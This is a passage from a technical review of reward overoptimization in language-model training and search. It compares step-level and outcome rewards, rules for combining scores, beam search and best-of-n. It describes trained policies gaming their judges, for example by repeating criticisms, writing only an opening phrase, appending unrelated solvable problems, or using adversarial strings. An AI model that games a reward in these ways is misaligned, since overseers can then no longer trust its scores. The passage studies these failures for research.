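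They therefore switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match. In long runs, the model then repeated identical criticisms, and the process reward rose while the model's choices became less accurate. Repetition can raise precision if the scorer counts every copy as a match. For example, if a person made two points and the model writes four criticisms, one of which matches, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.33. Four more copies of the matching criticism raise precision to 0.625 and F1 to 0.56, above the 0.5 threshold for the bonus. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scorer to check for repetition first.

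*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) has the best-controlled comparison of two rules for combining step scores. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice medical questions using only a process reward model's scores. Two runs differed only in whether they rewarded each response by its lowest or its average step score. With the lowest score, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points and the reward levelled off at about 0.75. With the average, the reward approached 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below its starting point. Responses without a readable answer received no reward, which rules out the "Thank you" strategy.

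How scores are combined also matters when a judge grades a list of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the wording of every criterion fixed, and each change to how the grades were combined made the trained model's answers more appropriate. A KL penalty, different weights and a shorter length limit did not stop the collapse. But using the lowest score as the reward does not always work. In one experiment in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a reward equal to the lower of two scores preserved 69 per cent of the reference performance in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and only 7 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

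### Is density to blame?

Much of the evidence suggests that these faults come from aggregation, not density. Fan and colleagues combined the step scores into one reward per response, so both of their runs had a density of one, and averaging the scores still led to overoptimization. The split-up steps in *ScalePRM* and the repeated criticisms also appeared with a single reward per response. In the PURE experiments, the minimum rule delayed the failure more than tenfold while the judge still scored every step.

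The objection is right that summed step scores cause an early peak because they reward length, and that this would happen even if the whole sum were given at the end. But overoptimization continued after the researchers bounded the return, and some of that remaining overoptimization does come from scoring steps.

A remaining weakness is that the policy decides where its steps begin and end. A blank line started a new step in PURE, and a tag did so in *ScalePRM*, so the policy could change its number of rewards by changing its formatting, which it can't do with an outcome reward. Summed step rewards are safe from this only if splitting a step in two leaves the total unchanged. In that case, let Φ(s) be the total reward for reaching the text s from the prompt. The reward for a step from s to s′ must then be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a difference in potential. The rewards for a complete response add up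 to Φ of the finished text, which is in effect an outcome score. So the only summed step rewards that formatting can't manipulate are outcome rewards spread over the steps.

Rewarding steps as they are produced adds another source of error because the judge must score unfinished text. If a complete response consists only of "Thank you", a judge that reads all of it can tell that the answer is missing, but a judge that scores the first step before reading on can't tell whether an answer will follow. Checking for a final answer blocks this exploit but doesn't make the judge better at predicting what comes next.

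The largest differences come from the reward model itself. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, kept PURE's minimum rule and compared two process reward models built from the same base model and the same collection of solutions. One learned from human labels on the steps, and the other from a language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. The two did almost equally well at picking the best of eight answers, averaging 60.0 and 60.1 per cent. In training, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates with the reward model that used human labels, but completed its training with the other and showed no sign of reward hacking. On a third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, both reward models eventually failed. Gadetsky and colleagues don't have a full explanation for the difference, but it shows that neither the rule nor the density of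 the feedback determines when training fails, and that accuracy at selecting answers predicts this poorly.

Of the studies here, only Rahman and colleagues compare step judges with an outcome judge at equal density. All three of their judges started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and gave one verdict per solution as the reward. Two judged every step before giving that verdict, and the third gave only the verdict. Without restrictions on format, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judges then approved the whole response. The policy took 50 to 100 updates to exploit the step judges in this way and about 400 to exploit the outcome judge. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in every case. A rule that allowed one answer and nothing after it prevented this. Under that rule, the policy trained with the judge that explained its step verdicts averaged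 47.4 per cent, against 43.9 per cent for the policy trained with rewards for verified answers.

This is a single experiment with an exploit that is easy to block, but it suggests that step judges can have errors that a policy finds sooner, even when the reward arrives only once. This is the part of the case for faster overoptimization that still applies when the return is bounded. It supports the third of the four steps in the argument for an earlier peak, that the dense proxy's errors are no smaller, but only for some judges. The PURE runs support the second step, about speed, because training with process rewards reached the same accuracy in less than a third of the updates. A policy that learns this quickly may also reach the judge's errors sooner, which makes the later part of training the most dangerous. Gradually withdrawing the step rewards can help. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment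 Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's process reward kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell, and reducing the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem.

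## Selecting at every step instead of once at the end

Step rewards change several things in a training run at once, including how fast the policy moves, how training assigns credit and often what the total reward is. Search avoids these complications because it leaves the policy's weights fixed. A judge chooses among the policy's outputs, and the number of candidates determines how strong the selection is. The same judge can score each response once, when it is complete, or at every step, so researchers can vary the frequency of feedback and hold everything else fixed except what the judge reads. A judge that selects at every step has to score unfinished text.

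### Three ways to spend the same samples

Best-of-n selects once, among complete responses. Stepwise selection samples several candidates for the first step, keeps the best, samples several continuations of it for the second step, and repeats this until the response is complete. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this with blocks of a fixed number of tokens. Its judge, called a prefix scorer, learns to predict the average final reward the starting policy would earn by continuing from a given partial response.

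Beam search keeps several partial responses alive instead of one. In the version from *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a search with a budget of 16 and a width of 4 starts with the policy writing 16 candidates for the first step. The judge scores them and the search keeps the best four. The policy then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A good partial solution that the judge slightly underrates can survive because it only has to be among the best four.

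### How far selection moves the outputs

Choosing the best of 16 whole responses produces a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats from the original model. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the text before it, so the log ratio of its new to old probability is a sum over steps. The KL divergence of the whole response is therefore the sum of the average divergences at each step. Choosing the best of 16 at each of ten steps produces at most 10 × 1.84 = 18.4 nats, even though both methods generate 160 steps in total. Best-of-n on whole responses would need about 250 million samples to reach 18.4 nats.

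These figures come from a formula, and the real divergence can be much lower. Beirami and colleagues prove that for n candidates the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. With 16 candidates, the error is below 0.05 nats if no output has a probability above 0.0001. A step like "105 ÷ 7 = 15" does not meet this condition, because a competent policy writes nearly the same line all 16 times, so the judge has almost nothing to choose between.

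Papers on stepwise selection report bounds of the same size. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which selects among blocks of 16 tokens, reports a bound of 2.9 nats with two candidates per block, 9.4 with four, 18.1 with eight and 27.7 with sixteen. Mudgal and colleagues restrict their comparisons to less than 10 nats because earlier work had found significant overfitting beyond that. With six candidates per step, the bound for a ten-step response would already be close to that limit.

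Stepwise selection also needs less sampling to reach a similar KL divergence. Choosing between two candidates at each of ten steps produces a divergence of at most 1.93 nats, about the same as best-of-16 on whole responses, but the policy generates 20 steps instead of 160. This is consistent with Mudgal and colleagues' finding that stepwise selection reached the same reward as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. They measured the proxy reward, so their result shows only that the proxy score rises faster per sample.

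Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to choices among whole responses, and KL is unreliable for comparing different methods, so the formula may not apply to stepwise selection at 18.4 nats. If it did, stepwise selection would do worse than no selection at all, because with the illustrative coefficients used earlier, gold reward peaked at 4 nats and the gain was gone by 16.

The extra KL need not do any harm, as a simple model shows. In the model, the quality of a ten-step response is the sum of ten independent step qualities, all normally distributed with the same spread, and the judge adds independent normal noise to each. The best of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Without noise, picking the best of 16 whole responses therefore gains 1.77 standard deviations of response quality, while picking the best of 16 candidates at each step gains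 1.77 standard deviations of step quality ten times. Since a step's standard deviation is 1/√10 of a whole response's, the ten gains add up to 5.6 standard deviations of response quality, about 3.2 times as much.

Noise in the scores shrinks both gains by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 3.2. The square root of the KL divergence also rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If we plot gold reward against the square root of KL, as Gao and colleagues do, both methods lie on the same straight line, with stepwise selection further along it. This is the simplest case of the same-curve hypothesis, in which gold reward never peaks. Gold reward can fall only if the judge's errors depend on what the steps contain, just as they must depend on what the responses contain when it scores whole responses.

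### Beam search against best-of-n

Snell and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. The policy was a version of PaLM 2, prompted with a few worked examples. They tested it on 500 competition mathematics problems, with accuracy as the gold reward. The same process reward model guided both best-of-n and beam search. For best-of-n, its score for the last step was the score of the whole solution. For beam search, it also ranked the partial solutions after every step. Both methods then added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total.

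Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-n at small budgets. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions per problem, the advantage shrank, and beam search often did worse than best-of-n. The researchers sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts, and compared the methods at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

| Problems | Beam search as the budget grew | Best-of-n as the budget grew |
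|---|---|---|
| Two easiest groups | Accuracy declined | No such decline |
| Third and fourth groups | Consistently better than best-of-n | Consistently behind beam search |
| Hardest group | Little progress | Little progress |

Some solutions that exploited the judge ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Both resemble the failures in training with summed and minimum step scores, although here the search never summed scores across steps. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy problems the judge is mostly right, so stronger selection mainly amplifies whatever irrelevant features the judge has learned to reward. On harder problems the policy seldom finds a right answer on its own, so guidance along the way helps more than the judge's errors hurt.

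They also tried a search that looked ahead. To score a step, they had the policy continue for up to three more steps and the judge score the result. This generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, even though looking ahead should make the scores more accurate. The researchers attribute this partly to the more powerful search exploiting the judge. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that looking three steps ahead takes four times as much compute per candidate, so a budget of 64 covers only 16 candidates.

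This experiment is good evidence that selecting at every step can make the peak come after fewer samples. It doesn't show that the overoptimization curve itself got worse, because the researchers compared the methods at equal budgets, not at equal KL or equal proxy reward. Keeping the top quarter of candidates after each of ten steps can produce a KL of up to 10 × log 4 = 13.9 nats, even before the final choice, whereas best-of-256 produces about 4.5. Beam search may simply have gone further past the same peak.

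Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on public human labels for another model's solutions, but even best-of-n exploited it easily. They replaced it with one trained on their own policy's attempts. Scoring only finished solutions had not prevented exploitation of a reward model that wasn't trained on the policy's own solutions.

Later studies don't reproduce the pattern across difficulty levels. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), search guided by a judge at first did better than repeated sampling, but the advantage had eroded by 16 samples, and the erosion was worse on difficult and unfamiliar problems. A possible explanation is that harder problems leave more room for guidance to help but also make the judge less reliable, and that which effect is larger depends on the judge.

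*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a case in which more search helped throughout. A language model scored partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 by how likely they were to become good complete answers. Beam search improved with every increase in budget, from four candidates per step to twenty, and best-of-n improved consistently with the number of samples. However, when the policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beam search did worse on science questions than writing one answer, particularly at the smaller budgets.

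### How many candidates a noisy judge can support

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate when a search becomes too wide. They consider a single selection among n candidates, only one of which is right. The right candidate is better than the others by Δ, and the judge adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The right candidate gets one draw, while the best-scoring wrong candidate gets a selection bonus, the largest of n − 1 draws.

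The size of the bonus follows from the tail of the normal distribution. The chance that one draw exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), so among n − 1 draws we expect about (n − 1)e^(−t²/2) to do so. This equals one when t = √(2 log(n − 1)). The highest wrong score therefore lies about

σ√(2 log(n − 1))

above the true quality of the wrong candidates. Setting this bonus equal to the quality gap Δ and solving for n gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful pool:

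n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

In their beam search, a width of k produces k² candidates at each step, so the maximum width is the square root of the pool size, rounded down.

| Signal-to-noise ratio Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |

The ratio is squared inside an exponential, so a modest improvement in the judge allows a much wider search. Raising the ratio from 2 to 2.33 nearly doubles the pool.

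The formula is pessimistic in two ways. First, it overstates the selection bonus at these pool sizes. For 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, while the exact average of the largest of 15 normal draws is 1.74σ. Second, and more importantly, selection still beats chance when the highest-scoring wrong candidate outscores the right one on average. With 16 candidates and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the pool is six times the supposed maximum, yet the right candidate still comes first about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random choice. Selection by score beats random selection at any pool size, as long as the noise is independent and equal for all candidates and the right one is better. The selection bonus explains why the gains from search shrink and why winning scores are inflated, but it can't by itself explain a loss.

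Dalal and colleagues then tested two judges on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One judge was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it, and the search selected for predictable text. The other was a process reward model trained on mathematics. The search algorithm was the same for both judges, which each scored every step. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. At width 1, the policy writes one step at a time with no selection.

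| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the judge, the widest search left Qwen's score unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the process reward model, all three policies gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The standard errors are large, up to 3.7 points at width 4, so the size of any single change is uncertain. But the contrast between the two judges holds for all three policies.

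This doesn't really confirm the formula, because the researchers never measured Δ or σ. They inferred from the results that the maximum width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model. They also couldn't look for the process reward model's turning point, because a single subject and random seed at width 4 took about a week on one GPU.

The losses with perplexity probably come from errors that favour wrong steps. In one closely examined domain, 44 per cent of selections had a margin below 0.1 between the two best candidates, and in one problem a wrong partial solution beat the right one by 0.009. Such near-ties make selection close to random, which would produce flat results like Qwen's. To do worse than a single sample, the search must select wrong steps more often than chance would. Perplexity plausibly causes this because a confident mistake can be more predictable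 than a careful correction.

The experiment does support the conclusion that the judge's accuracy determines whether selection at every step helps. The feedback was equally frequent with both judges, but it helped with one and hurt with the other. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found smaller differences of the same kind among trained judges. It kept the policy and the beam width fixed and varied only the process reward model. With 12 continuations of each partial solution, the best judge beat one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9 per cent on each of two mathematics benchmarks. A judge trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse than both, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

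### Small errors that compound

A judge's small errors at each step can compound into large ones over a long response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that samples each next step instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The probability of choosing a step is proportional to the policy's probability for that step multiplied by the judge's value for the resulting text. If the values are exact, meaning that each equals the average final score the starting policy would reach from that text, the method produces exactly the intended distribution. For a suitable choice of final score, this is the distribution that training with a KL penalty aims for.

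Their example uses strings of H letters. The starting policy picks each letter from a, b and c with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. The exact value of a partial string with no c is the chance that the remaining letters also avoid c, which is (2/3)^k when k letters remain. Once a string contains a c, its value is zero. With these values, the method never picks c and picks a and b equally often, so every acceptable string is equally likely.

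Now let the judge overrate every string that ends in a by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1, each value is within 10 per cent of the truth. But at every position the method now picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 per cent. Over H letters, the expected number of a's rises in proportion to H, while its normal random variation grows only with √H, so the excess becomes easier and easier to see. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs, and prove that it is at least of order

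min(ε√H, 1)

With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.06 for 10 letters, 0.19 for 100, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. At 10,000 letters, the output distribution barely overlaps the intended one, even though no single value is off by more than 10 per cent.

This example still produces only acceptable strings, though in the wrong mix, so it isn't a case of overoptimization. Gold reward falls when the small preference is for something harmful. For example, if a solution is right only when all 100 of its steps are right, a preference that lowers each step's chance of being right from 99 to 98 per cent lowers the solution's chance from 37 to 13 per cent.

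Another of their examples does lose reward. The policy writes a string of zeros and ones, and the reward is the share of ones. The judge's values are correct except that they arrive one step late, so the value after each digit reflects only the digits before it. The judge therefore gives a zero and a one the same value at every choice, and the method writes both equally often, for an average reward of 0.5. Exact values would have raised it to 0.73. The loss here isn't overoptimization, because the mistimed feedback doesn't optimize the reward at all.

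### When the errors don't compound

The errors stay bounded if the judge's values are consistent with one another, meaning that the value of every partial response equals the average value of its possible continuations, weighted by the starting policy's probabilities. Such values are exact for some final reward, even if it is the wrong one. Each step multiplies a response's probability by the ratio of the new value to the old one, so in the product all the values between the first and the last cancel. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation, with sums instead of products. If every value is within 10 per cent of the truth, the total variation distance from the intended distribution is at most √(2 log 1.1), or 0.44, however long the response is.

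The judge in the letter example is inconsistent because it gives a bonus to a string that ends in a, but withdraws it as soon as the next letter is b. By then the method has already picked the a and can't undo the choice. A consistent judge that favoured a at every position would have to keep the bonuses, so it would overrate a string with 20 a's by far more than 10 per cent relative to one with none. A consistent judge therefore can't have both a small error in every value and a steady preference at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues note that training a judge by ordinary regression on partial responses doesn't ensure consistency.

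Their repair is to let the search go back. The algorithm treats all partial responses as a tree and wanders through it at random. From any partial response it can add a step, with a weight equal to the policy's probability for that step times the judge's value for the longer text. It can also delete the last step, with a weight equal to the judge's value for the current text. (Half the time it stays where it is, a technicality that guarantees that the process settles down.)

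This removes the error because the weights become symmetric when each is multiplied by the starting policy's probability of the current text. Moving from a text to a longer one then has the same weight as moving back, which is the longer text's probability times its value. A random walk with this symmetry spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete response has only one connection, to the text without its last step. The walk therefore visits complete responses in proportion to their starting probability times their own final value, so the judge's errors on unfinished text don't affect their relative frequencies. In the letter example, the bonus makes the walk more likely both to add an a and to delete it.

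The algorithm takes longer than writing a response straight through. The number of moves needed grows with the square of the number of steps in the response, H, and a walk that stops at a fixed time will often stop at an unfinished response, so the algorithm may have to restart many times. The total grows roughly with H³, which the researchers say a refinement can reduce to H². For a response of 32 steps, H² is 1,024, compared with 32 for writing straight through.

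In experiments with trained judges, backtracking came closer to the intended distribution on the letter task, and its advantage was larger for longer strings. When a small language model wrote tests for a Python function, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70 on the researchers' scale, but it did not clearly improve the types of object the tests used or their variety.

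The full guarantee requires the exact final score, which limits how much backtracking can reduce overoptimization. If the final score is an imperfect proxy, the algorithm samples text that the proxy scores highly. Backtracking removes the extra error from judging unfinished text, but it produces the same policy that an outcome reward would, with the same flaws.

### Paths that don't come back

Ordinary beam search never returns to strings it has dropped, so it can fail even when the judge makes no errors. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the starting policy writes strings of zeros and ones, picking each digit at random. With 20 digits, every string that starts with 1 earns 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise earns nothing. Continuing at random from an initial 0 therefore earns 1/1,024 on average, half as much as continuing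 from an initial 1. A judge with exact values initially ranks every string that starts with 0 below every string that starts with 1, and beam search drops all the strings that start with 0 unless its width exceeds 512. The judge correctly predicts what the starting policy would achieve alone, but the search should rank strings by what the policy could achieve with continued guidance.

Selecting among whole responses doesn't easily solve the problem, because only one random string in 2,048 earns the full reward. By contrast, sampling in proportion to probability times value earns at least 1/3 on average here, because it can still start with 0.

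*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates search errors from reward model errors. Its beam search ranks partial responses by the policy's own probabilities, estimated from samples, instead of using a step judge. A reward model only chooses among the finished responses. The analysis assumes that the best response is also the most likely at every step. The paper shows that without this assumption, a search that keeps one path can discard the best response at least three-quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. The losses that Dalal and colleagues found with perplexity suggest that the assumption often fails in practice.

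Where it holds, the chance of losing the best response during the search falls exponentially with the number of samples per step, provided the search ignores candidates that it samples only rarely. More samples don't reduce the loss from the reward model's errors, because it can still score a worse response higher at the end. Their bound on this loss is proportional to the reward model's typical error on the starting policy's outputs, multiplied by the square root of 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of writing the best response. If the best response takes ten steps, each with a probability of one half under the starting policy, a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a loss of up to 0.64. They also prove that in the worst case no beam width or sample size improves on this bound by more than a constant factor.

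## Reasons why step-level feedback may delay overoptimization

More samples can't correct a reward model's errors, but better supervision might prevent some of them. Outcome rewards reinforce right answers that rest on faulty reasoning, and they reinforce every part of a successful response, including parts that didn't contribute to its success. Step-level feedback could fix these weaknesses, and fixing either one could make the gold reward peak later or higher. But most studies that report such a benefit changed something else along with the feedback density, and often the other change explains the result better.

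### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a model finishes the pencil problem with 15 − 3 = 11 and 11 × 2 = 24. The two mistakes cancel out, so the answer is right and an outcome reward reinforces both steps, while a reliable step judge would reject them. Lucky answers are much more common when there are few answers to choose from. If a policy reasons soundly on 10 per cent of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 32.5 per cent right, and more than two-thirds of those right answers are guesses. The answer check is then a proxy for sound reasoning, which is the gold reward.

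In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often models reached right answers through faulty reasoning. They had people check the reasoning behind right answers to primary-school maths problems, and counted a solution as faulty if any step was wrong. One model learned by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and another by imitating solutions that people had written out. The two got similar shares of the answers right, but about 20 per cent of the first model's right answers came from faulty solutions, compared with about 11 per cent of the second's.

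This is evidence that training on final answers alone allows bad reasoning, but not that dense rewards prevent it, because the second model learned from worked examples and received no rewards. When the researchers used reward models to choose among many solutions, the share of faulty ones fell to around 4 per cent, with little difference between reward models trained on step labels and those trained on final answers. The outcome-trained reward model's scores for individual steps even agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from, possibly because recognizing a bad step is easier than predicting from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right.

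In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger difference on harder problems. They trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps, and scored each solution by multiplying the model's estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, this model picked a correct answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The process reward model was ahead at every number of solutions tested, and its lead grew as that number increased. We would expect this if its errors were harder to exploit, since choosing the best of 1,860 solutions is fairly strong selection, with a KL divergence of up to 6.5 nats. The lead was also larger on recent science and mathematics exams, where the process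 reward model scored 72.9 per cent and the model trained on final answers scored 63.8 per cent, with 100 solutions per question.

(These are historical results. Current models solve nearly all problems of this kind, so only the comparison between the judges is still of interest.)

The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the two judges learned from different solutions. The outcome judge had more than ten times as many, while the step labels concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version in which the large process reward model took the place of the human labellers. It labelled one set of solutions for three kinds of small judge:

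- one learned from a label for each step, up to the first mistake
- one learned from a single label per solution, which was positive only if the large model approved every step
- one learned from a single label per solution that recorded only whether the final answer was right

The judge with step labels selected the best solutions, regardless of how much training data it had or how many solutions it chose from. The judge with the large model's single labels came second, and the judge that relied on final answers came last.

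The gap between the last two judges is the most informative, because both were trained with one label per solution. Only the large model marked solutions wrong when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Much of the protection against lucky answers therefore comes from checking the reasoning, which doesn't require more labels. The further gain from step labels probably comes from showing the judge where a solution goes wrong. All three judges gave each finished solution a single score when choosing among solutions, so the experiment supports using dense labels to train a judge but doesn't test dense rewards for training a policy.

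### When the judge rewards style

A learned step judge can also make errors of its own. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of open process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, by editing solutions or questions and recording how the scores changed. The table gives the average change for the 7-billion-parameter judges, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen judge | Skywork judge |
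|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both judges were correctly unaffected by rewording. But hiding the question barely changed the Qwen judge's scores, and an invented assumption barely changed the Skywork judge's.

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, the judge, and they tracked accuracy separately. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With the Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model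 had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistakes for the judge to detect.

To find out what the Skywork judge was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy scored 0.246 before training, so they attribute 43 per cent of the gain to style. With the larger Skywork judge, rewording ordinary solutions lowered scores by only about 0.02, so most of the drop seems to come from habits the policy picked up in training. The other 57 per cent doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero.

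A judge's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. The researchers also searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On problems not used in the search, the best string raised the small Skywork judge's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but the larger one's only from 0.320 to 0.377. It slightly lowered the Qwen judge's score, yet the Qwen judge was the one that a policy defeated completely within 100 updates.

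These results undermine the argument that step judgments leave few ways to cheat, but they don't show that outcome judgments leave fewer. The experiment had no outcome judge for comparison, and the problems were so hard for the policy that it had few right solutions to reinforce. The feedback also wasn't dense, because each response received a single reward, either the Skywork judge's score for the last step or the Qwen judge's lowest step score. The experiment tests whether a judge trained to assess steps is a safe target for optimization, and these two weren't. In the only direct comparison at equal density, by Rahman and colleagues, the step judges also did worse until the researchers restricted the format of the responses.

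This can be reconciled with the results of Lightman and colleagues. A capable policy rarely stops after one introductory sentence, so best-of-n seldom has such a response to choose, but reinforcement learning can make it common. A judge can therefore rank ordinary solutions very well and still have a weakness that only training uncovers. The argument for step judgments is stronger when they supplement an answer check rather than replace it. If a response is rewarded only when its answer is right and the judge accepts its steps, neither an empty response nor a lucky answer with a visible mistake in its steps is rewarded. Tiwari and colleagues also recommend combining the two checks.

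### Which parts of a response get the credit

Even when the reward is accurate, an outcome score doesn't tell the policy which parts of a response earned it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that this increases the risk of overoptimization. If a response has T tokens and a single final reward R, the advantage of token t is approximately

γ^(T−t) · R − V(s_t)

where V(s_t) is the value network's prediction before that token. If the predictions are close to zero, as they may be early in training, nearly all the advantages have the same sign as R. Every token in a successful response then becomes more probable, including a stock opening phrase that did nothing to help. Standard GRPO does the same by design, because it gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage.

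The effect can be large in a small batch. Suppose half of 16 responses begin with "Certainly", the word makes no difference, and every response has a 50 per cent chance of success. The success rates with and without the word will typically differ by about 25 percentage points through luck alone. With 1,600 responses, the typical difference is 2.5 points.

However, these accidents are random. The word "Certainly" is as likely to look harmful in the next batch as it was to look helpful in this one, so the effects largely cancel over many updates. Better credit assignment reduces the random drift that remains, much as shaping does.

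If the reward model actually overrates "Certainly", the word earns a higher reward in batch after batch, and a method that traces the reward to its source will credit the word more precisely than an outcome reward does. Better credit assignment makes the policy less likely to learn features that happened to accompany a high score, but it can speed up the exploitation of features that the proxy wrongly rewards. This is the main weakness of the argument, because overoptimization comes mostly from these wrongly rewarded features.

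The method that Chen and colleagues propose doesn't remove the shared sign, either. It divides a response's reward among its sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In practice, it uses the resulting weights to scale the advantage of the whole response:

A_t = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w_t / w̄)]

Here A is the advantage of the whole response, w_t is the token's weight, w̄ is the average weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the weights matter. Clipping limits extreme ratios. No weight is negative, as with the attention weights of Chan and colleagues, so a useless phrase in a good response can receive less credit than the rest but not a penalty.

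In their experiments with Gemma-2-9B, the full method reached a higher proxy reward than ordinary PPO and also moved further in KL. GPT-4o-mini rated the full method's responses better in about 53 per cent of comparisons and PPO's better in 36.5 per cent. This is a real improvement in quality at the end of training, but without a gold-reward curve, the policy may only have moved faster towards the same peak.

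Chen and colleagues regard sentences as a safer unit of feedback than single tokens, because people judge whole responses and dividing those judgments among tokens can magnify noise in the reward model. Their results support this only in part. Token-only weighting was less stable early in training at high learning rates, but at ordinary settings the token-only version came closer to matching the full method than the sentence-only version did.

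### Tokens, segments and repeated sentences

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards to segments of text, a unit between the token and the sentence. They started a new segment wherever the original model had high uncertainty about the next token, because they expected the rest of a phrase to be easier to predict than its beginning. Their reward model scores every segment but is trained only on people's preferences between whole responses, with each response's score being the average of its segment scores. They trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with PPO and had GPT-4-class models compare its answers with a reference model's on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval.

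| Training reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89 | 25.1 |
| One score per response | 27.05 | 31.3 |
| Score per sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 |
| Score per token | 27.82 | 27.2 |
| Score per segment | 31.05 | 34.0 |
| Segment judge, one average score at the end | 27.15 | 30.9 |
| Whole-response judge, applied to each segment | 14.39 | 11.1 |

Segment-level feedback did best, but results did not improve steadily as feedback became finer. Using the whole-response judge on every segment (last row) left the policy worse than before training, with answers less than half as long, because the judge had never learned to score segments.

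The row above it comes close to isolating the effect of density, because the same segment judge supplied the rewards in both runs. Giving its scores segment by segment instead of as one average at the end added 3.9 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. But the objective changed too, since the dense run maximized a sum of scores and the sparse run maximized an average. The dense run's results also depended heavily on how the researchers normalized the scores, which they adjusted for position because scores tend to differ between the beginning and end of a response. Without any normalization, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 31.05 to 19.64 per cent, although the feedback was just as dense.

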